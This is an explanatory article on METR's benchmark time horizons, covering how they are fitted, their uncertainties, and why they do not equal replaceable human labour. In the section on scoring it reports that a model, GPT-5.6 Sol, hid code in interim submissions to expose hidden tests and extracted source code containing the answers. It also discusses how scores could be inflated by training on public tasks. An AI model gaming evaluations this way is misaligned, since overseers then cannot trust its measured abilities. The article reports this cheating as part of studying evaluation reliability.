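# Why an AI model's time horizon on a benchmark is not the amount of human work it can replace

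## What does a time horizon measure?

A time horizon measures what an AI model can do, in units of human working time. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, have the model attempt the same tasks, and find the task length at which the model succeeds at a given rate, by convention 50%. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds in about half of its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit, introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which applied it to software and research engineering. METR has since added new models, and its plot of time horizons against release dates has become one of the best-known charts of AI progress.

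METR's time horizon chart is easy to misread. A five-hour time horizon doesn't mean that a model can take over five hours of somebody's work, and an eight-hour one doesn't mean that it can cover a working day. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople reposting the chart on X, often stating and sometimes implying that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, which said that people often misinterpret the plot because the measures behind it are complex.

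The hours in a time horizon measure how difficult a task is, based on how long people took to do it. The model's own working time isn't used in the calculation. A score in hours is easy to mistake for a quantity of labour because employers buy labour by the hour.

### How METR makes the number

METR starts with a task suite, a fixed set of tasks that it gives every model. Each task has written instructions, a place to submit the answer and, in almost every case, a program that scores it. The March 2025 suite had 170 tasks. Most of the longer ones came from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours, and seven came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour problems in machine learning research. The other 66 were single steps of a programmer's work that take 30 seconds or less, which METR added to measure older and weaker models.

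The tasks vary widely in length. Identifying which of four file names belongs to a shell script takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, because the programmer has to infer the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies on past data, if possible thirtyfold, by writing custom code for graphics chips.

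The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. In the questions and answers on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. METR's typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

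METR sets human baselines by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as a two-hour task (the square root of one times four), whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half hours. The March 2025 paper used more than 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours of work. Where METR has no usable baseline, it relies on an estimate, usually from a researcher or other expert, which introduces its own errors.

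METR then turns the model into an agent by connecting it to software that gives it tools and returns the result of each action. The agent works on each task alone, within limits on time and on the amount of text it may process. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times per task, and METR now runs each agent six times.

Every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human level. On the RE-Bench problems, for example, the agent must match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Most scoring is automatic, but METR's staff also review suspicious runs for cheating, and for some models their decisions affect the result more than anything else does. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the model had concealed code in interim submissions to expose a task's hidden tests, and had extracted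 hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's standard rule counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave the model a time horizon of about 11 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

What remains is to fit a curve. For each model METR plots success against the logarithm of human time, so that going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from eight to sixteen, and fits an S-shaped logistic curve:

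p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the time horizon and b is the slope, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of success by exp(−b). METR chooses the h and b that make the observed passes and failures most probable, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. The 80% time horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.8 on the same curve.

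All this assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI, and that each tenfold increase in human time adds the same amount of difficulty. The first assumption holds on average. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' average success. The second assumption is more doubtful. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models using a flexible curve instead of a straight line. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks, and was close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Today's models are well past that flat stretch, but part of the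 early growth in time horizons happened within it.

### A worked example

For example, METR measured GPT-5's time horizon in August 2025 as 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*).

GPT-5's success rate is 80% on 25-minute tasks, which means odds of four to one. The time horizon of 137 minutes is 2.45 doublings longer, so b is the natural logarithm of 4 (1.386) divided by 2.45, or about 0.57. An eight-hour task is 1.81 doublings above the time horizon, so the formula gives a p of about 0.26. GPT-5 could not be relied on for a two-hour task, but on this curve it still has roughly one chance in four of completing an eight-hour task.

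The same calculation works for a later model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was the leader in March 2026 but has since been overtaken. In a note that month on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) put the model's 50% time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. The note also implies an 80% time horizon of a little over an hour, which makes b about 0.4.

| Human time for the task | GPT-5, chance of success | Claude Opus 4.6, chance of success |
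|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% | 90% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 81% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 56% |
| 24 hours | 13% | 40% |

The two columns come from different versions of the task suite, so the comparison is rough. The time horizon grew about fivefold from one model to the other, while the chance of success roughly doubled on an eight-hour task and barely changed on a fifteen-minute task. These gains are much smaller than a reader would expect if they took the time horizon to be an amount of labour.

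Some of the flatness in the second column is an artefact. Strong models now and then fail very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can accommodate those slips only by sloping more gently along its whole length. METR tested this by rewriting Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. The improved record produced a *lower* 50% time horizon, nine hours instead of twelve, while the 80% time horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. A headline number that falls when the model does better is a strange sort of stock to draw labour from. (METR tried a range of other curves as well. Reasonable alternatives cut the 50% figure for recent models by up to 35%.)

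### The suites, and where the number stands now

A time horizon depends on the suite of tasks used to measure it. METR's March 2025 suite had 170 tasks, of which only 14 took people eight hours or more. That was enough when the best model in the paper, OpenAI's o3, had a time horizon of 110 minutes, but it was no longer enough by the end of the year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or longer, but METR had human timings for only five of these longer tasks.

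The new suite, introduced in January 2026, shifted models' scores even though the models themselves had not changed. GPT-5 went from 138 minutes to 214, and a 2023 version of GPT-4 dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributed most of these shifts to the tasks themselves and to chance, and thought the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It called the new suite an improvement, which seems fair.

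The new suite soon ran short of hard tasks too. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Although she works at METR, she declined to take the specific number literally. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public, about 15% of the suite, lowered the same model's time horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

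METR responded in November 2026 with tasks that it expects to take people far longer than the old ones, and with more open-ended tasks that call for judgement. Models did less well on the more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results as evidence on how far public models might speed up AI research. They add in the rest of the title that such capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that some of these capabilities are still growing exponentially.

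Time horizons have grown much faster in recent years than over the whole period the chart covers. Kwa and colleagues found that they doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, from 2019 to early 2025. Time Horizon 1.1 gave a doubling time of 131 days, a little over four months, for the years since 2023, and Newsroom America also gives four months for the chart as it stood before the November update. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows a little more than threefold in a year, while one that doubles every four months grows eightfold.

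The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any single model's time horizon. If a suite happens to contain easy tasks, every model's time horizon rises together and the growth rate stays about the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the time horizons themselves changed much more. Claude Opus 4.5 had a published time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in January 2026, when Thomas Kwa, a main author of the March 2025 paper, wrote in a note for METR that he had no idea whether the true figure was three and a half hours or six and a half.

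### What the number is not

Kwa wrote the note because he kept seeing the same misunderstandings, and METR also addresses several of them on its page. Four matter most for anyone who wants to use a time horizon to estimate an amount of human work.

A time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one attempt what a programmer would write, test and rewrite, and partly because they have less to look up. A model with a 12-hour time horizon may spend only an afternoon on a task that takes a person 12 hours, whether it succeeds or fails.

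A time horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent can be left alone. An agent could solve short problems all night without having a longer time horizon. And when Kwa wrote, no task in the suite required an agent to interact with a person, so the suite offered no evidence on how often somebody would have to intervene. He points out that nobody can say whether a model with a time horizon of three years could do a three-year project without a manager, or only with a manager's usual feedback. His own description of the measure is less careful than the rest of the note. He calls it the amount of "serial human labor" that AIs can replace with a 50% success rate. This sounds much like the popular reading, but "serial" excludes the thousand separate problems, the AI fails half the time, and the labour has to resemble the tasks in the suite.

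The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is an average over very different tasks, so a task shorter than the horizon isn't necessarily safe to hand over. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its time horizon. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Whether such a model can do a two-hour task therefore depends mostly on the task, and retrying won't help with the ones it consistently fails.

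Models succeed more often on shorter tasks, but the success rate rises slowly as tasks get shorter. In the March 2025 paper, the 80% time horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, and a model still fails about one in five tasks of that length. Kwa notes that some work, where mistakes are serious and hard to spot, is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Nobody has a usable time horizon for that level. He estimates that METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths to measure a 99% time horizon, with well under 1% of the tasks faulty. If 2% were faulty, a perfect model would score only 98%, and its 99% time horizon would come out as zero. Extrapolating GPT-5's curve to 99% gives a time horizon of about half a minute, but METR did not fit the curve for that purpose.

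Kwa adds that a model with twice the time horizon will not automate twice as much work. People may have to step in half as often, but the failures will probably be more complicated and take more labour to fix.

Finally, a time horizon does not measure the share of jobs AI can do, because its calculation uses no data about jobs. To estimate that share, we would also need to know how a job's hours divide among tasks of different lengths and kinds, and how reliably each task must be done. METR did not draw its tasks from any occupation's working week. Kwa says that METR, like most makers of benchmarks, mostly builds tasks that models cannot yet do but may manage within a year or two. That is sensible for tracking progress, but it makes the tasks unrepresentative of anyone's work. On its page, METR gives other reasons why a time horizon of eight hours would not let AI automate all jobs: the human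 times are those of people new to the project, the tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and nearly all of them come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

Limiting the tasks to a few fields can affect a time horizon more than any choice made in the fitting. METR applied the same method to other fields and found fairly similar time horizons in mathematics, but ones 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, where poor perception held the models back. Those ratios come from earlier models and may have narrowed since. If they held for Claude Opus 4.6, its time horizon of twelve hours in software engineering would correspond to about 7 to 18 minutes for using an office program on screen.

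## Whose hour does the number count?

A time horizon is measured in the hours a skilled outsider would need. METR's testers know the field, but the task and any code that comes with it are new to them. An employee doing the same task at work usually knows the code, the people who rely on it and what went wrong last time. METR calls this knowledge context. A software maintainer, for example, can often guess the cause of a bug from earlier bugs in the same program, while an outsider has to read the program first.

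METR once measured what context is worth, using its own software. Kwa and colleagues collected five recent issues (requests to fix or change something) from code that METR's staff maintain. They recorded how long the maintainers took, gave issues to outside contractors as well, and had maintainers grade the results. They report that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, a range that rests on four pairs of times:

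| Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Ratio | Maintainers' verdict on the contractor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | Ready to use |
| 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 5.7 | Needed changes first |
| 5 minutes | 69 minutes (on a slight variant) | 14 | Ready to use |
| 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19 | Usable, with small flaws |

Four pairs of times are too few to establish a general multiple. Three of them are for five-minute jobs, where getting to know the code can easily take longer than the fix. The contractor with the lowest ratio hadn't really finished the job. The longest job took a maintainer almost four hours, and METR has no contractor time for it.

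Still, a gap of this kind changes how much of an employer's work an hour on the chart represents. In *Against the METR graph*, written for Transformer, Nathan Witkin imagines a task that takes METR's testers five hours but takes an engineer with more relevant expertise only one. A model that completes it has done one hour of that engineer's work. The ratios in METR's four pairs are larger than Witkin's and would shrink the five hours to between 16 and 53 minutes.

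The ratio probably falls as tasks get longer, though. Kwa and colleagues also had contractors try six tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software. The benchmark includes estimates of how long each fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. Four fixes with estimates under 15 minutes took the contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two with estimates of one to four hours took between two and three hours, about as expected. Six tasks are very little evidence, but they suggest that missing context partly adds a fixed amount of time, about an hour, for getting oriented. If so, a task that takes an outsider five hours might take an employee closer to four hours than to one. Neither experiment timed both outsiders and employees on a task that long.

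On the other hand, Kwa and colleagues think their testers are much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would mean that an ordinary employee would take longer than the recorded times.

METR also ran three models from 2024 on its own issues, and their success rates roughly matched what the contractors' times predicted. The maintainers' times were a poor guide. The easiest issue for a maintainer, writing simple comments in ten files, took under five minutes, but the models failed it in all of about 30 attempts. Contractors often struggled because they didn't know the tools, whereas the models knew the tools but had trouble navigating the larger body of code. Even so, an outsider's time seems to be the better predictor of what a model can do, although an employer would rather know how long an employee would take.

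### Recruitment and pay

Witkin's main complaint is about the testers. For HCAST, which supplies most of the longer tasks, METR recruited 140 people, mainly through its employees' professional networks. The March 2025 paper used 286 of their successful attempts, about three per task, and many testers did several tasks. Witkin argues that nobody can generalise from such a sample to software engineers, let alone to the "humans" in METR's publicity.

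METR gave Transformer no comment before publication, but Kwa's note for METR that month discusses some of the same issues. He agrees that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. He calls METR's conventions reasonable judgement calls, says that consistency mattered most, and thinks that different conventions could change a time horizon by more than a quarter. This is a fair defence of the chart as a comparison between models, but it doesn't answer Witkin's point about the word "humans".

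Witkin also objects to the pay. Testers earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus a bonus for success and a larger one for being the fastest on a task. He argues that testers with little hope of the speed bonus earned more by working slowly, which inflated the times. Kwa and colleagues write that their scheme encouraged testers to guess quickly or give up, because they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Both effects are plausible, but neither side has measured them.

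Padding is better documented in the shortest tasks. METR's staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, testers spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across tasks, they spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information. Witkin counts both as inflation. The first clearly is, but the second is less clearly so, because engineers also look things up at work.

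### Failed attempts, averages and guesses

People often fail METR's tasks. Of 558 attempts at the longer ones, 286 succeeded, and METR leaves the failures out of its human times. If one tester solves a task in two hours and another gives up after six, METR records two hours, although the second attempt shows that the task would take some skilled people more than six. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to account for patients who are still alive when a trial ends, could use that information. METR chose not to use the method because many testers failed for reasons that wouldn't affect a model, such as boredom or an interruption.

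When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failed attempts in the November 2026 reanalysis, time horizons rose by between 28% and 47%. A published figure of five hours would become roughly six and a half to seven and a half hours. So on this point METR's human times are too short, the opposite of what Witkin alleges.

Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for their human testers, who failed some of the tasks. It was about an hour and a half, although METR paid the testers for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider this figure artificially low because the testers had an incentive to give up. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* gives more weight to the human failures, and defines a model's horizon as the longest task length at which the model is more reliable than METR's testers. By that definition, horizons double every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months by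 METR's measure over the same period.

The new measure depends heavily on how well the human testers did. According to a comment under *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would be only 35.9 minutes if better-motivated people did about twice as well on METR's longest tasks. This comparison is not a sound basis for concluding that models outlast people, and the commenter agrees that METR needs better data on human performance.

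The choice of average has a smaller effect. METR uses the geometric mean because it predicts models' success better than the ordinary mean does. Kwa estimates that using the ordinary mean would raise the human times by about 25%.

Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of the 228 tasks as having no usable human timing, so the length of these tasks is an expert's estimate. In its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR checked such estimates against tasks that people had later completed, and found that 80% were within a factor of four of the true length. A task estimated at four hours could easily take one hour or sixteen. Single timed attempts were only slightly more accurate, with 80% within a factor of three. METR (2026) also revised its human times for 26 existing tasks when it enlarged the suite in January 2026.

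Random errors like these probably make the longest recorded times too high on average, since the tasks at the top of METR's range are there partly because they are long and partly because some of their times were overestimated. METR's note suggests that correcting for this would lower the leading models' time horizons by about 30%, though it can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. A simpler check, which treats every task over eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowers them by 10% to 15%. The corrections for noise and for failed attempts are therefore similar in size and opposite in direction. They roughly offset each other, but only by chance, so this is no reason to trust the published figure to the hour.

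### Too few long tasks

Even with perfect human times, a time horizon would be uncertain because the suite has so few long tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's published figure of 4 hours 49 minutes had a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates such intervals by repeatedly drawing a random new suite from its existing tasks, with some repeated and others left out, then refitting the curve each time and taking the middle 95% of the results. This measures how much the time horizon depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite, but METR treats the human times as exact in the calculation.

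Only tasks near a model's time horizon help much in estimating it. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique from April 2026, points out that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks under four minutes, which is almost no help in telling whether its time horizon is 8 hours or 20. Running the model more times on each task doesn't help much either. Nguyen and Fithian found that models either passed every run or failed every run in 83% of cases, while METR's usual assumptions would predict about 60%.

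The same shortage is central to the argument of *how to game the metr plot*, a December 2025 LessWrong post by shash42. During 2025 the leading models' time horizons rose from about one hour to four, and the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours, but its published time horizon was 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks between two and four hours, which were mostly cybersecurity exercises. METR had also published descriptions of the tasks, so a company could raise its score by training on similar ones. shash42 doesn't accuse anyone of doing this on purpose, but notes that AI companies already focus on cybersecurity and machine learning.

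METR can check part of this by leaving out its public tasks. For most models, this changes the 50% time horizon by no more than 5% to 10%, though Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, with a large drop. The check would detect a model that had memorised public answers, but not one that had trained heavily on the same kinds of problem.

The April critique asks why METR doesn't simply pay for more long tasks. METR staff replied in the comments that there is a real shortage of long tasks and that money is only part of the difficulty. Collecting the existing, incomplete human timings took several researcher-years. Most work that takes a person more than 16 hours isn't self-contained, so longer test tasks also become less realistic. METR helped build one new set of very long tasks, but models had partly mastered it before it was finished.

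The fitting method also matters more with so little data at the top. Until March 2026, a mistake in METR's method made every curve slightly too shallow, and fixing it lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

### Which errors could bend the trend?

An error that multiplies every human time by the same amount changes every time horizon but not the doubling time. If all METR's times are five times too long for an experienced employee, a model with a five-hour time horizon has a one-hour horizon in that employee's time, but both horizons double at the same rate. Most defences of the chart rely on this fact. Kwa and colleagues calculate that halving the level of the time horizons would delay a forecast of month-long horizons by about seven months, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by almost five years.

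Witkin replies that the errors vary with task length. He argues that anyone needs some minimum time for a very short task, but experts might do the long tasks much faster than METR's testers did. Suppose METR's times are right for five-minute tasks and five times too long for five-hour ones. A 60-fold rise on the chart, from five minutes to five hours, would then be a 12-fold rise in experts' time, from five minutes to one hour. That is 3.6 doublings instead of 5.9, so each doubling would have taken about 65% longer than the chart shows, and a doubling time of seven months would become about eleven and a half.

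Kwa answers that the suite's task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. Spread over that range, the same fivefold error would lengthen the doubling time by only about a fifth. This argument works for the trend since 2019 but much less well for the last year or two, which cover a shorter part of the range. Kwa reports that his colleague Tom Cunningham raised a similar concern: most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

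The little evidence on the direction of the error goes against Witkin. In METR's two small comparisons, outsiders lost the most time on the short tasks. If tasks were measured in insiders' time, early models would therefore look weaker and growth would look faster. The effect could be large. Using SWE-bench Verified and its estimated task times, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. They suspect that the low estimates for easy tasks explain part of the difference.

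ErnestScribbler tested the trend more directly, and doubling times barely changed. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%, far from the "enormous" intervals Witkin expected. But this method uses the differences among METR's testers, so it can't detect a bias they all share. A shared error as large as the typical spread between testers would raise or lower time horizons by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler also notes that if METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger testers, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, which could change the doubling time. Only METR has the data to test for this bias.

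Witkin isn't persuaded by the similar trends on other benchmarks. In a reply to readers at Transformer, he says that many of the human times for those benchmarks are annotators' guesses, and that AI companies train their models hard to do well on all of them. Both points are reasonable, and the first applies to SWE-bench Verified.

In *how to game the metr plot*, shash42 suggests that METR's exponential trend follows almost automatically from assuming a logistic curve. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that many other curves produce the same trend, and posted a deliberately crude one as an example. Another commenter added that the trend depends on when models solve the next task, which the choice of curve doesn't affect. These replies seem right about the past, but the shape of the trend is less certain. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026)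 fitted four reasonable statistical models that matched METR's data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

Nguyen and Fithian raise a deeper problem with using human time as the unit. Difficulty for AI hardly rises as tasks go from taking people 2 minutes to taking them 30. Correcting for this substantially changed the estimates for six models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and moved some of them outside METR's confidence intervals. Nguyen and Fithian then plotted each model's general ability score without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published time horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the corrected time horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of models' ability on its tasks but have a scale in hours that is accurate in some places and misleading in others.

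## How do benchmark tasks differ from tasks at work?

Even if the human timings were perfect, METR's tasks would not be a fair sample of work, because most work can't be turned into a test task. A task in the suite has to be self-contained, clearly worded, repeatable, affordable to run many times and gradable by a program. Each requirement is reasonable, but each excludes some work that employers pay for.

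Benchmark tasks have to be repeatable at a reasonable cost, which rules out some work. At about eight runs on each of 170 tasks, Kwa and colleagues needed about 1,360 attempts per model, and every attempt at a task had to start from the same state. Nobody can restart a negotiation with a real supplier eight times. A task that used $1,000 of computing power per attempt would add $8,000 to the cost of testing each model. In a passage quoted by Transformer, Kwa and colleagues also explain that very few of their tasks punish a single mistake, partly because this makes human baselines cheaper to collect. If one slip could ruin a day's work, METR would have to pay for many failed days to get one usable completion time.

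METR also removes or revises unclear tasks. For the January 2026 suite, it added 73 tasks that had passed its quality checks, removed 15 and revised 53. Those it removed or revised generally had confusing descriptions, errors in the scoring program, or loopholes that let a model score well without doing the work. These are sensible changes to a test, but employees still have to handle confusing requests, and finding out what the other person wants can be the hardest part.

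METR has no fixed rule for choosing tasks. It says that revising the suite showed how important it is to define the range of tasks it wants to measure. In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa describes a compromise between realism, variety, and the cost of building and running tasks. The resulting suite could be harder or easier for AI than typical work of the same length. METR looks for tasks that models can't do yet, which may make the suite harder, but it also prefers clean tasks, which makes it easier.

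Some of the tasks also have published solutions, which models may have seen in training. Witkin reports in Transformer that about 34% of HCAST has published solutions. He matched 35 families of similar tasks to the March 2025 suite, and found that HCAST's developers had listed 11 as having public solutions and 10 more as having public tasks but no public solutions. Programmers also look up published fixes at work, but they are less likely to find one for a fault in their company's private code.

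### The same eight hours at a company

One task in the suite, rated at eight hours, is to speed up a trading tool. The instructions specify that the tool should be made thirty times faster using custom code for graphics chips, and it must keep all its functions.

An eight-hour job at a trading firm might instead begin with a manager saying that the analysts find the same tool too slow. The engineer first has to find out which analysts, and what they are doing when they have to wait. Most of the delay may come from loading the data, in which case new code for the graphics chips would hardly help. Or perhaps the analysts would be happy with a tool three times faster. The engineer might spend half the day working out what the benchmark's instructions already specify.

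Kwa and colleagues list five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones. All five could arise at the trading firm:

| Difference | METR's tasks | The job at the trading firm |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | A program grades the result, which limits the form of the answer and the need for judgement | The analysts decide whether the tool is now good enough |
| Other agents | The agent never has to coordinate or compete with other autonomous agents | The engineer has to agree the changes with colleagues |
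| Resources | Few tasks require careful use of a scarce resource | Other teams need the same graphics chips |
| Mistakes | Very few tasks punish a single error | A small error in the results could lead the firm into a bad trade |
| Surroundings | Usually, little changes unless the agent changes it | A colleague edits the same code that afternoon |

METR's longer tasks aren't trivial, though. According to Kwa and colleagues, a ten-minute task can be the easiest meaningful step of a real project, such as configuring a common piece of open-source software. The shortest tasks that could be worthwhile projects on their own take about an hour, and the eight-hour ones are valuable pieces of software. An employer who has already worked out exactly what the software needs could assign a task very like the benchmark one. Longer jobs are harder to assign this way because, as Kwa points out, most work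 that takes people months requires collaboration.

### Do models improve more slowly on messier tasks?

METR uses the term "messiness" for features such as unclear goals and changing conditions. To study the effect of messiness, Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 factors, including whether resources are limited, the situation is novel or the environment changes. They rated only tasks that take people a minute or longer, and gave each one an overall score.

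Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of similar length. But success rates rose at a similar pace in the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks, and they found no sign that progress on the messier half was levelling off.

Witkin puts more weight on the low success rates. No model in the March 2025 paper got above 30% on the messier half, and he argues METR should have made this its main result. Those models are now far out of date. The 30% also can't be compared directly with the best model's score of roughly 50% on the whole suite, which includes 66 very short tasks that have no messiness rating. Still, a single time horizon hides the difference between clean and messy tasks.

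Kwa and colleagues classified what went wrong in 31 failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work. o1 did this in only two, but it gave up too early in 16, twice as many as GPT-4. The comparison isn't quite even, because o1 had solved more of the easy tasks and so its failures were on harder ones. The researchers also noticed that agents still seemed to struggle when they got no clear feedback on their work or had to seek out information they hadn't been given.

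The messiness test covers only a narrow range, however. Even in the messier half of METR's suite, a program scores every task. The comparison shows that a moderate amount of messiness lowered success without noticeably slowing progress, but it can't show how fast models improve at work that no program can grade. Kwa and colleagues accept that progress could be meaningfully slower on the tasks that AI would have to do to automate a software engineer's job.

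A shorter time horizon on messy work matters much more if it is also growing more slowly. Suppose a model's time horizon on messy work is a quarter of its time horizon on clean tasks. If both double every four months, the one on messy work stays two doublings, or eight months, behind. But if it doubles only every eight months, then after two years it will have grown 8-fold while the other has grown 64-fold. The gap will have widened from a factor of 4 to a factor of 32, and a chart based on clean tasks would become a steadily worse guide to messy work.

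### Training on tasks that a program can check

The way AI companies train their models is one reason to expect faster progress on clean tasks. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model repeatedly attempts a problem whose answer a program can check. The program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. The program might run software tests on code or compare the model's answer to a math problem with a known answer.

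A developer can repeat this on enormous numbers of problems because nobody has to read the attempts. The method is much harder to apply to a decision such as which research direction to pursue, because the results may take months to arrive and experts may still disagree about whether the choice was good.

METR's tasks are well suited to this kind of training, because, as Kwa writes, anything a program can grade can also be used to train a model. He says it would be hard to build gradable tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance at all, since METR would essentially have to make them more realistic than the AI companies' own training tasks. Even if a company has never seen METR's tasks, a model that has practised on thousands of similar problems gets better at that type of problem. It may also learn habits that help less elsewhere, such as working until every test passes, which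 is a good strategy only when somebody has written the right tests.

Some evidence suggests that progress has been uneven in this way. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies have deliberately targeted both fields, where programs can easily check answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up similarly on tasks that are harder to check. It found no speed-up on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, and suggests that this may be because companies haven't focused their recent training on that kind of test. However, it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so it could have missed a speed-up.

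Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check. He sees checkability as a matter of degree. He says the usual training methods still work when checking is difficult, though they take longer, and some of what models learn from checkable tasks carries over to others.

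One of his examples is Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, which aims to reproduce realistic legal work. GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Another benchmark tests taste in AI research by having models design experiments. A model with better taste finds more efficient designs and needs less computing power to reach the same result. Progress on this test sped up around the start of 2026.

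These results are good evidence that AI is not improving only at mathematics and coding. They are weaker evidence that it is improving equally fast at all kinds of work, and Todd acknowledges that it may be improving more slowly than average at research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing. Benchmarks also favor skills that can be scored. The one for research taste measures how much computing power a model saves. Choosing which question to study also takes taste, but is much harder to score.

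### How much do time horizons vary between kinds of work?

The differences between fields can be larger than any METR found within its suite. In METR's 2025 comparison, time horizons on software tasks were 40 to 100 times as long as on tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. Screen-based work is therefore about two years behind if time horizons in both fields double every four months, and three to four years behind if they double every seven months.

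A reader replying to Witkin at Transformer took the same comparison as evidence that exponential growth probably isn't limited to software. That could be true even if the gap between fields is very large, because AI can start far behind in a field and still improve quickly. But if the gap is that large, an employer can't assume that a time horizon measured on software applies to a job in another field today.

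Kwa also mentions real-world coffee-making, for which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of only about two minutes. On METR's original suite, the same model's time horizon was 122 minutes, about 60 times longer. The LessWrong post *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* rated the tasks within that suite on several factors and found that models were unusually strong on some kinds of task, though its author had checked only some of the ratings and had doubts about the method. The author thinks the contrast is greater across all possible tasks.

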